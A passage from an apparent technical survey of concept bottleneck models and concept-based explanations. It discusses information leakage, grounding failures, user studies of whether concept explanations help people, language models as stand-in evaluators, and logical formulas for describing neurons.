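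Leakage has two other causes. One is a small $\lambda$, which makes training favor accurate answers over accurate concepts. Raising $\lambda$ reduced leakage in soft models but never to zero, and very large values made some models fail at the task or leak more again. The other is the format of the concept values. A concept that is either present or absent needs only one bit, but a score between 0 and 1 can carry much more information, and a logit or a vector can carry more still.

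Their guidelines follow from these causes. Before building a bottleneck, the designer should train several classifiers on the true concepts, starting with a linear one. If only a flexible classifier is accurate enough, the model's final step should be flexible too. If none is accurate enough, the concept list is incomplete, and the designer should add concepts or accept that the data don't suit this kind of model. The concept format should hold no more information than the labels need, and a soft model should have a fairly high $\lambda$, chosen with the help of the leakage measures. Designers of label-free models can't follow most of these guidelines because they require true concept labels.

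Concept embedding models represent each concept with vectors, which by design breaks the guideline on format. Parisini and colleagues point out that removing up to 90% of the bird attributes leaves the accuracy of such a model essentially unchanged, so it can hardly depend on the named attributes. Alshami and colleagues tested models on birds by deleting concepts one at a time, starting with the most important. Over the whole process, an embedding model's accuracy averaged 47%, compared with 7% to 11% for the other models.

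Parisini and colleagues also suggest why these models often respond well to corrections. Each concept has two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction selects the true one. On two of five datasets, the true vector contained more information about the answer than the false one. In those cases, a correction improves the model's answer partly by giving the model information about the correct answer.

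How harmful leakage is depends on where the extra information ends up. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) argues that when the concepts are incomplete, extra information about the answer can be useful if it is well controlled, but that it is always undesirable for a concept to contain information about other concepts. A separate residual path, like the one in hybrid post hoc models, at least keeps the extra information out of concept scores such as "white breast".

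### Penalising everything but the concept

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective. The usual objective requires each score to predict its concept but doesn't limit what else the score can contain, so on this view the model has no real bottleneck. In the worst case, a score could encode the whole image and still satisfy the objective.

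Their minimal concept bottleneck model adds the missing restriction as a third term. If $z_j$ is the logit for concept $j$, training minimises roughly

$$L_Y + \beta\, L_C + \gamma \sum_j (z_j - t_j)^2$$

where $L_Y$ and $L_C$ are the errors in the answer and in the concepts, and the target $t_j$ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The scores 0.91 and 0.97 correspond to logits of about 2.3 and 3.5. The new term pulls both towards 3, which is a score of 0.95 for either species. Training also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each logit. Even before the pull takes effect, this noise would reduce the success of the best threshold from 100% to about 72%.

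A fixed target also determines the value a corrected concept should take. A probability of 1 corresponds to an infinite logit, so ordinary bottlenecks that pass on logits set a corrected concept to a high value from the training data, usually the 95th percentile. In the example, that is the value for the second species. Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting many concepts in an ordinary bottleneck could increase the error. In their model, a correction sets the logit to 3 or −3, and at mild and medium settings of $\gamma$ their model benefited more from corrections than the other models did.

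To test what the scores retained, they left some factors off the concept list and measured how much the scores reduced uncertainty about those factors beyond what the true concepts did. In one test, the model had to name the shape of an object in an artificial room, and the omitted factors included the colours of the floor and walls. An ordinary bottleneck removed 18.1% of the uncertainty about these colours and 20.6% of the uncertainty about the room's orientation, which has nothing to do with the answer. With the minimal model, the figure for the colours fell to 2.5% at its mildest setting and to zero at its strictest.

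At the mildest setting, the model still named every shape correctly, although a hard model with the same concepts got only 30% right. The scores must therefore have still contained the shape itself, which the test missed because it covered only the omitted factors. At the strictest setting, accuracy fell to 30%, about as high as the concepts allow.

The penalty had less effect on photographs. On CIFAR-10, the strictest setting lowered the retained information only from 18.5% to 17.6%, while accuracy fell from 73.8% to 70.5%. For birds, the retained information fell from 3.8% to 2.4% and accuracy from 77.6% to 73.5%. The method may also be sensitive to its settings. Almudévar and colleagues report that it identified about 96% of bird attributes correctly, but Alshami and colleagues got 72% when they trained it.

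### Why meaningless concepts are accurate

A more basic problem with post hoc bottlenecks, which read concepts off an existing network, is that they can give accurate answers even when their concepts mean nothing. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) replaced the concept directions with random ones and trained only the final classifier. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose with the number of random directions, and bottlenecks built on named concepts did only marginally better than random ones of the same size.

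A linear classifier can reproduce a network's answers from meaningless concept scores if those scores determine the layer's activations. Suppose a layer has two activations, $a_1 = 3$ and $a_2 = 1$, and two arbitrary "concepts" have scores $s_1 = 2a_1 + a_2 = 7$ and $s_2 = a_1 - a_2 = 2$. Neither score means anything, but together they determine the activations, since $a_1 = (s_1 + s_2)/3$ and $a_2 = (s_1 - 2s_2)/3$. The classifier can combine these formulas with the network's final layer.

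A real layer has hundreds of activations, so it might seem that undoing the mixing would take hundreds of scores. But activations tend to stay close to a region with far fewer dimensions. If they lie in a flat subspace with $m$ dimensions, whose directions form the columns of a matrix $U$, and the random directions form the rows of a matrix $P$, then the scores are $s = Pa$, and

$$a = U\,(PU)^{+}\, s$$

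where $(PU)^{+}$ is the matrix that reverses the mixing. This almost certainly works as soon as there are at least $m$ random directions, however many activations the layer has. If the region is curved, the number needed still grows mainly with $m$, but the classifier has to be more flexible.

The result shows that accuracy can't distinguish named concepts from random ones, but not that the named ones are just as meaningless. Limiting the number of concepts per decision, as De Santis and colleagues did with an average of five, should make accuracy more informative, because undoing the mixing requires many scores at once.

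### Concepts learned from the wrong images or labels

Schmalwasser and colleagues ask whether the concept scores match the true concepts on the images the model will classify. They call this "faithfulness", but it is a question of grounding. Like Nicolson and colleagues, they used Elements, a set of artificial images of simple objects whose shape, colour and texture are known. The model had to sort pictures of a single object into 36 classes.

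For each set of concepts, they compared a final step trained on the concept scores, as in a normal bottleneck, with one that used the correct rule. The rule assumes that each score measures the concept it is named after, so "red", "striped" and "square" lead to the class "red striped square".

| How the model learned its concepts | Concepts right | Trained classifier | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
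| True labels, the task's own images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| 25% of labels wrong at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The second row shows what happened when the images were mismatched. The model learned concepts such as "striped" from pictures of abstract patterns, and it recognised the concepts in such pictures 98% of the time. On the pictures it had to classify, the directions it had learned for these concepts measured something else. The accuracy of the correct rule fell to 21%, but the trained classifier adapted to whatever the directions measured and stayed at 100%, so the usual accuracy measure would not have revealed the problem.

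Post hoc models often borrow their concept images from another dataset, so this mismatch is a practical risk. Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest a check that needs no concept labels for the task's images. They train a second classifier to distinguish the borrowed images from the task's images. Its error rate $\epsilon$ gives a distance of about $2(1 - 2\epsilon)$, which is 0 if the classifier does no better than chance and 2 if it makes no mistakes. In their tests, the correlation between this distance and the actual concept errors was above 0.9, but that figure comes from only four sets of artificial images. In general, the distance helps to set an upper limit on the error, so a large distance doesn't always mean a large error. The two sets of images may differ in ways that don't affect the concept.

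The result in the third row is possible even though a quarter of the labels were wrong, because random errors affect all images alike. If a quarter of the labels for "red" are flipped at random, red objects have the label 75% of the time and other objects have it 25% of the time. The scores become less extreme, but the boundary between red objects and others stays in the same place. Errors that follow a pattern move the boundary. For example, if a vision-language model labels every image that contains water as "boat", the concept called "boat" will come to mean water, and adding more images with the same errors won't help.

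The general condition concerns the average product of the labelling error and the activations,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde{c}(x) - c(x))\, h(x)\big]$$

where $\tilde{c}(x)$ is the label that the other model supplies, $c(x)$ is the true one and $h(x)$ is the list of activations. If this average is zero, training on the imperfect labels leads to the same concepts as training on the true ones. When the errors depend on something the network detects, such as water, it isn't zero.

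The last three rows show that the errors of real labelling models follow patterns. The most extreme case is Grounding DINO, an object detector that searches for whatever a phrase describes. Its labels led to concepts that were right 85% of the time, but the correct rule reached only 4% accuracy, close to the 3% expected from guessing. Schmalwasser and colleagues note that the detector struggled to find these concepts at all. Most concepts are absent from most pictures, so a model can score high accuracy by nearly always predicting "absent".

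These conditions are hard for Grounding DINO, which learned from natural photographs but had to label geometric shapes on a white background, so the 4% is weak evidence about its labels for birds. The proposed measure for comparing labelling models, the average correlation between labelling errors and activations, also needs more work. It ranks Grounding DINO (0.142) ahead of CLIP (0.152) and DINOv3 (0.155), the reverse of their order under the correct rule.

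### More accuracy than the concepts allow

Real photographs rarely come with a correct rule for deriving the class from the concepts, but a classifier trained on the true concepts gives an estimate of how well those concepts can predict the class. Alshami and colleagues made this comparison in *CBM-Bench*. One of their datasets, PartImageNet, has 158 classes but only 40 concepts, which are coarse parts that many classes share. A classifier given the true yes-or-no concepts was right about 12% of the time. The soft bottleneck models, which are supposed to use only these concepts, reached 71% to 75%.

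About 60 percentage points of their accuracy must therefore come from information that isn't in the named concepts. The models also predicted about 98% to 99% of the concepts correctly. The gap shows that scores can leak a lot of information even when concept accuracy is this high, although Alshami and colleagues suggest that such accuracy limits the leakage. Identifying one of 158 equally common classes takes about 7.3 bits. If that information is spread across 40 scores, each needs less than 0.2 extra bits, which might be only the difference between 0.95 and 0.97. The average leakage would be about 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would look negligible.

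Another test used synthetic images in which one attribute replaces another, to check whether models recognise an attribute on a bird that doesn't normally have it. The models detected the new attribute in only 28% to 34% of the images and still reported the old one in 39% to 50%. They probably memorise each species' list of attributes, recognise the species and then report the list. All images of a species share the same attribute labels, which encourages this.

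The detection rates are below the 50% expected from a coin toss, but that comparison makes them look slightly worse than they are. Most attributes are absent from any one bird, so "absent" is a reasonable default when the image is unclear. Still, with one exception, these models labeled at least 95% of attributes correctly on ordinary photographs, and that accuracy clearly doesn't carry over to new combinations.

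### Evidence in the wrong place

Another way to check a concept's meaning is to see which part of the picture its score depends on. Pascal-Part and PartImageNet come with outlines of the parts, so Alshami and colleagues could calculate what share of a concept's heat map falls inside the right outline:

$$\frac{\sum_{p \in M} A^+(p)}{\sum_{p} A^+(p)}$$

Here $A^+(p)$ is the heat map's value at pixel $p$, with negative values set to zero, and $M$ is the outlined part. The test used Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heat map from a late layer's responses, and was repeated with two other methods. The table gives the range over six bottleneck models.

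| Heat-map method | Birds | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 26–40% | 11–17% | 6–7% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 53–68% | 20–23% | 8–10% |
| Input × gradient | 22–29% | 11–12% | 5–6% |

On Pascal-Part, only 6% to 7% of the Grad-CAM evidence for a concept such as a tail falls on the part, and the figure doesn't exceed 10% with any method. For birds, most of the evidence falls in the right place with Guided Grad-CAM, but less than half does with either of the other methods. The methods also rank the models differently. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.62 on PartImageNet, but only 0.16 on birds and 0.10 on Pascal-Part, so the scores are no basis for choosing between models.

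The scores also depend on the size of the parts. A heat map spread evenly over the picture would score the share of the picture that the part covers, so a score of 6% is worse than chance for a part that fills a tenth of the picture but much better than chance for one that fills a hundredth. Blurry maps also spill more of their heat outside a small part than outside a large one. The low scores on Pascal-Part are good evidence that the heat maps aren't concentrated on the parts, but weaker evidence that the models ignore the parts.

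Concepts that a model discovers by itself have no outlines or true labels to check them against. Alshami and colleagues test whether each concept has one visual meaning. They take the 15 images with the highest scores for the concept, describe the highlighted region in each with the vision model DINOv2, and check whether the descriptions fall into clearly separate groups. By this measure, two models based on sparse autoencoders had the fewest concepts with several meanings. An older measure, based on a vision-language model's verbal descriptions of the regions, ranked the same two among the worst. Both measures agreed with people's judgements to some extent, the new one apparently more closely. Whether a discovered concept's name looks right may therefore depend on which other model is used to check it.

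### What the repairs cost

The simplest way to reduce leakage is to use hard concepts, which are passed to the final step only as yes or no. The final step then receives the same input for the two species with white breasts and can't distinguish them. Hard concepts can still carry a little extra information through the model's mistakes, for instance if it marks the white breast as absent for only one of the species. But a final step trained on the true concepts doesn't learn to use those mistakes. Parisini et al. and Alshami et al. both measured almost no leakage in models with hard concepts.

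The cost in accuracy varies enormously between the datasets in *CBM-Bench*:

| Dataset | Hard models | Soft models | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Pascal-Part | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |
| PartImageNet | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |

Hard concepts don't reduce accuracy on birds, where 112 attributes describe the species almost completely. On PartImageNet they lower it by more than 60 points, but the hard models come close to 12%, the accuracy achievable from the true concepts. The problem there is the list of concepts, and the soft models' higher accuracy hides it. The cause is less clear on Pascal-Part, because it has four times as many concepts as classes. One hard model reached 70% and another only 52% with the same concepts, so part of the loss probably comes from the difficulty of training hard models.

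Hard concepts don't make a model rely more on the right part of the image. On birds, 34% to 38% of the Grad-CAM evidence for the hard models fell on the right part, within the range of the soft models. A hard model can infer "white breast" from the shape of the bill and still output "yes" for that concept.

Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, address this by training the model on where each concept is. Their network divides a photograph into a grid of 16 by 16 patches, scores every concept in every patch, and takes the average as the concept's score:

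$$z_c = \frac{1}{256} \sum_{p} \big(w_c \cdot F(p) + b_c\big)$$

$F(p)$ is the list of activations for patch $p$, and $w_c$ and $b_c$ are the weights and the constant for concept $c$. Outlines of the parts guide the training in three ways. The activations inside a part must match the weights of its own concept better than those of other concepts. Patches inside the outline should have positive scores, and those outside should have negative ones. Blurring the part must lower the concept's score more than blurring another part of the same object does. After training, the model needs only the photograph, without the outlines.

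Yan and colleagues count a concept as correctly located if a 90-by-90-pixel window around the heat map's highest point touches the right region. The test is lenient because the window covers about a sixth of the picture, but it is equally lenient for every model. On birds, their model succeeded 98.4% of the time, compared with 56.2% for the best of twelve others. On the five other datasets with outlined or marked parts, it succeeded 83% to 99.9% of the time and again beat all the others.

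When the same model was trained without the outlines, its success rate on birds fell from 98.4% to 17.8%, but its accuracy (85.9% with outlines, 86.2% without) and its concept predictions hardly changed. Training with the outlines therefore improved grounding with almost no loss of accuracy, and it was impossible to tell from accuracy alone that the grounding was missing. The high accuracy depends on retraining the last block of the network that supplies the activations. With that block frozen, accuracy on birds was 75.5%, below the 84.4% of a plain linear classifier on the same network.

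The activations for one patch can contain information from elsewhere in the picture, so a concept's score can peak at the right part without depending on it. Yan and colleagues tested for this by removing parts from test images, using a different procedure from the one in training. Removing the right part lowered a concept's score by 0.20 to 3.26 standard deviations, depending on the dataset, while removing another part lowered it by at most 0.21. The dependence on the right part is clear at 3.26 but weak at 0.20. Without the blurring step in training, removing the right part lowered the score by 0.10 to 0.84.

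This repair mainly requires extra labour, but only a small share of the training images needs it. With concept labels and outlines for 5% of the images, the model still located concepts better than every other model did with its usual labels, and its accuracy stayed within 1.6 points of the fully trained version. Outlines suit parts such as beaks and wheels better than properties such as size or overall shape, which have no single location. The model also passes its concepts on as soft scores, so the score for "white breast" could depend on the breast alone and still differ slightly between two species whose breasts are equally white.

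## Do concept explanations help people?

Suppose a model identifies a bird as a Savannah sparrow, and the explanation lists "striped chest" and "white throat" as the reasons. A person might like that explanation, find both marks in the photograph, predict the model's answer for the next sparrow, or identify more sparrows correctly with the explanation's help. These are four different outcomes, and researchers sometimes measure one and draw conclusions about another. People can like an explanation without learning anything about the model from it, and someone who predicts the model perfectly may still copy its mistakes.

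### Liking an explanation

People can rate a model's explanations highly even when they haven't seen any. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), people played blackjack with advice from a concept bottleneck model and then rated its explanations from 0 to 1. The average rating was 0.78 among players who saw the concepts of an accurate model, and 0.74 among players who used the same model but saw only its suggested moves.

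Comparing two explanations gives people something more definite to judge, but people often disagree about which is more useful. *CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026) collected 900 pairs of explanations, each pair from two bottleneck models that had classified the same image. Three people, mostly students, chose the more useful explanation in each pair or called the two equally good or equally bad. All three agreed on 31.4% of the pairs and gave three different answers on 12.1%.

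### Recognising the concepts

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people recognise the concepts that an explanation shows them. A language model lists visible attributes of a class, such as "floppy ears", and a second model outlines them in photographs. The method then computes a CAV from the outlined pieces. The study compared this method with ACE, which clusters image segments, and MCD, which gives each concept several directions instead of one.

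Fifty-eight participants saw photographs with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five candidates, all from the same class. They also marked the candidates they could recognise and described each in a word or two. To compare the descriptions, Elisha and colleagues turned them into lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar meanings.

| | ConEx | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
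| Participants matched the concept correctly | 72.1% | 58.5% | 34.3% |
| Participants found the concept recognisable | 70.5% | 49.5% | 62.3% |
| Similarity of descriptions of the same concept (higher is better) | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts (lower is better) | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

Participants found MCD's concepts recognisable more often than ACE's but matched them correctly far less often. They also described MCD's different concepts in the most similar words, so several of these concepts may have looked the same to them. The matching task is therefore a better test than asking whether a concept is recognisable. Its percentages are hard to interpret on their own, because participants could choose up to three candidates or none, but the differences between methods are large.

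*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) used a simpler test. People saw five pieces of images, four from one concept and one from another in the same class, and were asked to pick the odd one out. Machine-learning experts found it 70% of the time and other people 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. Neither study's recognition test shows whether people learned to predict what the network would do.

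### How many concepts people can handle

People recognise a smaller share of the concepts in a photograph when they have a longer list to check. For *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) recruited 125 online workers and gave most of them photographs of places with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts to look for. These workers found 71.7% of the concepts present when the list had 8, 61.0% when it had 16 and 56.8% when it had 32. The median time per photograph rose from 17 to 46 seconds.

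Ramaswamy and colleagues then asked the workers to choose between shorter explanations and longer ones that matched the model more often. Of the workers, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. The often-cited limit of 32 concepts comes from this result, so it describes what people prefer rather than how well they recognize concepts. Recognition had already fallen by 11 percentage points from 8 to 16 concepts, and the recognition test didn't go beyond 32.

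Later studies have varied widely in how many concepts they show. Participants in *Clarity* (2026) saw up to 70 concepts and had to judge from those alone whether a model was right. Furby and colleagues put the concepts into a scrollable list. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), Bogani, Debole and colleagues built models with only six concepts. Building a smaller model is different from shortening the display. If a model adds up 50 concepts and the screen shows five, people have less to read but can't fully reproduce the model's answer.

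### Predicting the model

Predicting a model means naming the answer it will give, even when that answer is wrong. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) therefore counts how often participants chose the model's answer separately from how often they chose the correct bird. The distinction matters most when the model is usually right. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) selected texts on which the models were 80% to 90% accurate, so someone who ignored the explanations and classified every text correctly would have predicted 80% to 90% of the models' answers.

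Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, designed a harder test and ran it with 1,150 people. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's answers and heat maps, then predicted its answers for seven new images without heat maps. Hiding the explanations during the test matters because an explanation that merely gave away the answer would otherwise get a perfect score.

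In the first of three tasks, the network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. It was wrong on half of the images shown, so knowing the animals didn't help. The second task used leaves from two plant families that non-experts can't tell apart by shape, and the third used red foxes and kit foxes, which the network often confused. Fel and colleagues later ran the same test with concept explanations from CRAFT and ACE. The table gives the average accuracy over the three rounds and includes the two heat-map methods that helped most consistently or most strongly.

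| Explanation during practice | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Heat map (Grad-CAM) | 82% | 83% | 54% |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Concepts (ACE) | 71% | 79% | 47% |
| Concepts (CRAFT) | 94% | 86% | 52% |

People using heat maps had done barely better than guessing in the experiment with captioned pictures, but here heat maps helped in two of the three tasks. CRAFT was clearly better than the heat maps for huskies and wolves, where the concept to discover was an obvious part of the scene. For leaves, it beat the best heat map by about one percentage point. Fel and colleagues reused the earlier results for heat maps and for no explanation, so such a small difference between separately recruited groups means little.

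None of the explanations helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues had suggested that heat maps fail there because they show which parts of the image the network uses but not which features it detects in them. The two foxes look alike in those parts, so a person needs to know which detail of an ear or a snout matters. CRAFT is meant to supply this information, yet people who used it did worse than people without explanations. Either the suggestion is wrong or CRAFT's concepts are too coarse to show the relevant detail.

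Colin and colleagues also checked whether more faithful heat maps were more useful. They measured faithfulness in a common way, by removing the pixels that a heat map ranks highest and recording how far the class score falls. The maps that were more faithful by this measure didn't help people more, and may have helped slightly less. Elisha and colleagues suggest that faithfulness can make explanations easier to understand, because their method did well on both. But one method's success is weak evidence for a general link.

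Ramaswamy and colleagues found that concepts offered little advantage over plain examples. Workers ticked the concepts they recognised in a photograph, and the researchers calculated which of four kinds of place those concepts favoured. These predictions matched the model's 63% to 65% of the time. Workers who were shown ten example images per class instead of concepts matched it 60% of the time and needed less time. The study included only photographs for which the correct concepts led to the model's answer, so every mismatch in the concept-based predictions came from workers' mistakes in recognising concepts.

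### Deciding with a model's help

Furby and colleagues ran two studies to test whether people make better decisions with a concept bottleneck model. In the first, 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each judged ten photographs of skin conditions, either melanoma or a harmless growth called seborrhoeic keratosis. All saw the model's diagnosis and concepts and could change the concepts with sliders. Half also saw heat maps. The clinicians were right 78.3% of the time and the model 70%. The clinicians' accuracy was 81.7% with heat maps and 75.0% without them (p = 0.09), and it was almost the same whether or not they changed any concepts (p = 0.46).

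In the 88 of 120 judgements where clinicians left the concepts unchanged, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. This is higher than the model's 70% accuracy, and Furby and colleagues interpret it as over-trust. When clinicians changed concepts, they agreed with the model's first answer only 66% of the time (p = 0.03). Changing concepts may have made them more critical, or they may have changed concepts because they already doubted the answer. No clinician worked without the model, so agreement with its mistakes could mean that some photographs misled both.

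In the second study, 104 lay people played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. For half of them, the model chose the best move 98.9% of the time. The other half had a weaker model, which had a different design, was trained on aces and sevens, and chose the best move 81.3% of the time. (The 99.8% and 96.4% in the paper's section on agreement are the models' accuracies on the concepts.) Within each half, 13 people saw only the suggested move, 13 also saw the concepts, 13 could also change the concepts, and 13 had all of this plus heat maps.

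Seeing the concepts raised the share of best moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with the accurate model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with the weaker one (p = 0.042 for both models combined). Players who could change the concepts did not do significantly better than those who couldn't (p = 0.27). Players who changed concepts agreed with the model more often, which Furby and colleagues consider another sign of over-trust. But following the accurate model's advice more often would have been sensible.

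Furby and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which check for a difference in only one direction and give half the p-value of a two-tailed test. They report ten p-values, and the five below 0.05 all lie between 0.03 and 0.042. In two-tailed tests, all five would be above 0.05, even before correcting for running ten tests. The improvement from seeing concepts is therefore a tentative result, and the clinical study is too small to show whether concepts help doctors.

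Bogani and colleagues then ran two much larger studies with 705 participants in total, some of whom worked without a model. In one study, participants decided whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, they decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed, using marks such as "striped chest". Each participant classified ten items, and the model was right on eight of them.

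| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and its concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

People did better with concepts than with no support, but neither study found a significant overall advantage over showing only the model's answer. The combined accuracy was only slightly above the 80% people would have reached by accepting every answer. Concepts helped most clearly on emails the model got wrong, where people were right 55% of the time when they saw only its answer and 68% when they also saw fixed concepts (p = 0.047). Concepts can therefore reduce over-trust, although this effect wasn't significant for the sparrows.

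About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Without them, that group's accuracy on sparrows rises to 86%, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the answer (p = 0.049). But excluding them undoes the random assignment, so the people who remain may have been more careful. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference for emails. That weakens the objection, but extra care may help more with unfamiliar birds than with emails.

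They conclude that concepts are most useful when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and people actively use them. The first two conditions are hard to separate because the sparrow task was less familiar and also used concepts that were easier to see. When asked whether the model could outperform a novice, people who changed concepts rated it slightly lower than people who saw only its answer, probably because they had seen more of its mistakes.

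### When correcting a concept doesn't correct the answer

Clinicians in Furby and colleagues' study changed concepts 93 times, but only 14 of these changes altered the model's diagnosis. Blackjack players made 243 changes, of which 29 altered the model's answer. The changes usually made the concepts more accurate, but the accuracy of the models' answers mostly stayed the same or got worse. Only the weaker blackjack model gave better answers after people changed its concepts.

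One likely reason is that people and models give the same concept different weights. Suppose a model diagnoses melanoma whenever this score is above zero:

$$-1 + 2.0 \times \text{dark colour} + 0.4 \times \text{irregular border}$$

For one photograph, the model gives 0.2 for dark colour and 0 for irregular border, so the score is −0.6. A doctor considers an irregular border decisive and changes its value to 1. The score rises only to −0.2, so the diagnosis stays the same.

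The model's small weight for borders isn't necessarily a mistake in training. If irregular borders usually occur together with dark colour in the training images, colour already provides most of the same information, so giving borders much weight would improve the model's predictions only slightly. A doctor's weights come from medical knowledge and experience with patients. Furby and colleagues cite work by Barker and colleagues, which found that the concepts people identify vary widely and lead to worse predictions than the concepts a model identifies itself.

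Correcting one concept can even make a right diagnosis wrong. Suppose another model starts from −1 and adds 1.5 for each of two signs. It wrongly detects the first sign and misses the second, so its score is 0.5 and its diagnosis of melanoma happens to be right. If a doctor removes the first sign but doesn't notice the second, the score falls to −1 and the diagnosis becomes wrong. Simulated experts can keep correcting until every concept is right, but in the photographs where the clinicians changed any concepts, they changed only 2.5 of the 22 on average.

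Different weights are a less convincing explanation for the accurate blackjack model, because the best move follows from the cards and that model had learned the rule almost perfectly. Furby and colleagues classified 44 of the 55 changes by players who had this model without heat maps as experiments rather than corrections. Players who enter false values to see what happens will make the model's answers worse. Bogani and colleagues add that sliders are confusing for concepts that are either true or false, since a value of 0.6 for "the dealer has a ten" means little.

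Participants could only switch concepts on or off, and the final step of the models had been trained on true concept values. On photographs of sparrows, participants were right 88% of the time when they changed a concept and 79% of the time when they didn't. They chose when to make changes, so this doesn't prove that the changes helped, but it suggests that corrections can work when the concepts are clear and the model is designed to be corrected.

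### Language models in place of participants

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to use language models as substitutes. Karadag and colleagues had five small models that accept images score explanations from 1 to 9, then added up the scores. When people clearly preferred one explanation, it also had the higher total 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This rose to 83.3% when all three people shared the clear preference. With ties included, agreement was 56.9%, compared with about 35% for guessing.

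These figures are probably slightly too high, because Karadag and colleagues chose this scoring method from several alternatives using the same human judgements. When they asked the models to choose between two explanations, swapping the order changed the answer in 17% to 33% of cases. Scoring explanations one at a time avoids this problem.

Even perfect agreement would show only that the judge models can predict which explanations people prefer. They are told to judge faithfulness by whether the concept weights are "plausible", but they see only an image, an answer and a list of concepts, so they can't know what the classifier computed. Karadag and colleagues acknowledge that a high rank doesn't prove an explanation faithful. CaBM, the top-ranked model for birds, wasn't among the three models that people had compared, and three of its four creators also worked on *CBX-Bench*. Its rank would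 be more convincing if independent participants confirmed it.

Language models can also replace people in tests of prediction. *ConSim* (2025) gives a language model a description of the task and examples of a classifier's answers, with or without concept explanations. The language model then predicts the classifier's answers for new texts. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended this test in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* and found two ways to score well without learning about the classifier.

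The first is to solve the task directly. The classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so always giving the correct label would have matched it 50% of the time. Yet on several datasets, language models that were given only the task and the class names matched it more than 70% of the time. They must have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without seeing any of its answers. Adding explanations usually changed their predictions only slightly.

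*ConSim* tries to prevent this by replacing class names with labels such as "Class 0". Poché and colleagues also tested an explanation that gave the class itself as the concept, for example "surgeon" for a text classified as being about a surgeon. It beat every real concept method because it revealed what the anonymous labels stood for. They recommend including an uninformative explanation like this in every test, choosing more texts that the classifier gets wrong, and using tasks that the language model can't easily solve itself. They tested only fairly small models that didn't write out their reasoning. More capable models might make better use of explanations, but they would also solve the task better without them.

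## How can concepts be combined into logical rules?

Suppose a model adds 0.6 to its score for "banana" if a fruit is yellow, and another 0.6 if it isn't round. If the score has to reach 1, the fruit must have both properties. If it only has to reach 0.5, either one is enough. An explanation that lists only the two concepts and their weights is the same in both cases, so a person can't use it to work out what would have to change for the model to answer differently. From the rule "yellow AND NOT round", they can see that changing either property would change the answer.

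Some researchers use rules to describe networks that contain no explicit logic. Others build models in which evaluating a rule produces the answer.

### Formulas for single neurons

Network Dissection gives each neuron one label from a fixed list. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) keeps its overlap score but allows the label to be a logical formula. Suppose a neuron is active over 10 units of area and water covers 20, of which 8 are shared. The label "water" scores 8/22, or 0.36, which is the shared area divided by the total area the two cover. If 11 of the 20 units of water are blue, and the neuron is active on only one of those 11, then "water AND NOT blue" covers 9 units and shares 7 with the neuron, so it scores 7/12, or 0.58.

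There are too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas start with the ten best single concepts, combine each with every concept on the list in turn using AND, OR and NOT, keep the ten best results and repeat. They applied this search to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a network that recognises places, using 1,105 concepts. The average score rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. One neuron labelled "bullring" responded to sports fields in general, except football fields, and its score rose from 0.05 to 0.17.

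Part of this improvement comes automatically from allowing longer formulas. The best score can't fall, because the shorter formulas are still available, and a long chain of ORs can fit chance patterns in the images. Even at 0.099, the neuron and its formula share only about a tenth of the area they cover together.

Mu and Andreas also inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. Some formulas approximate a concept that the list had no label for. For example, Mu and Andreas interpreted "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" as a detector for vertical rails.

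The same search revealed shortcuts in a network that classifies whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. One neuron makes the network more likely to answer "contradiction" when "man" appears in the first sentence but not in the second. The better a rule fit a neuron, the less accurate this network tended to be when that neuron was active (a correlation of −0.60), whereas the correlation was positive in the image network (0.31). Rules about single words are too simple for this language task, so a neuron that fits one well probably reflects a coincidence in the training data.

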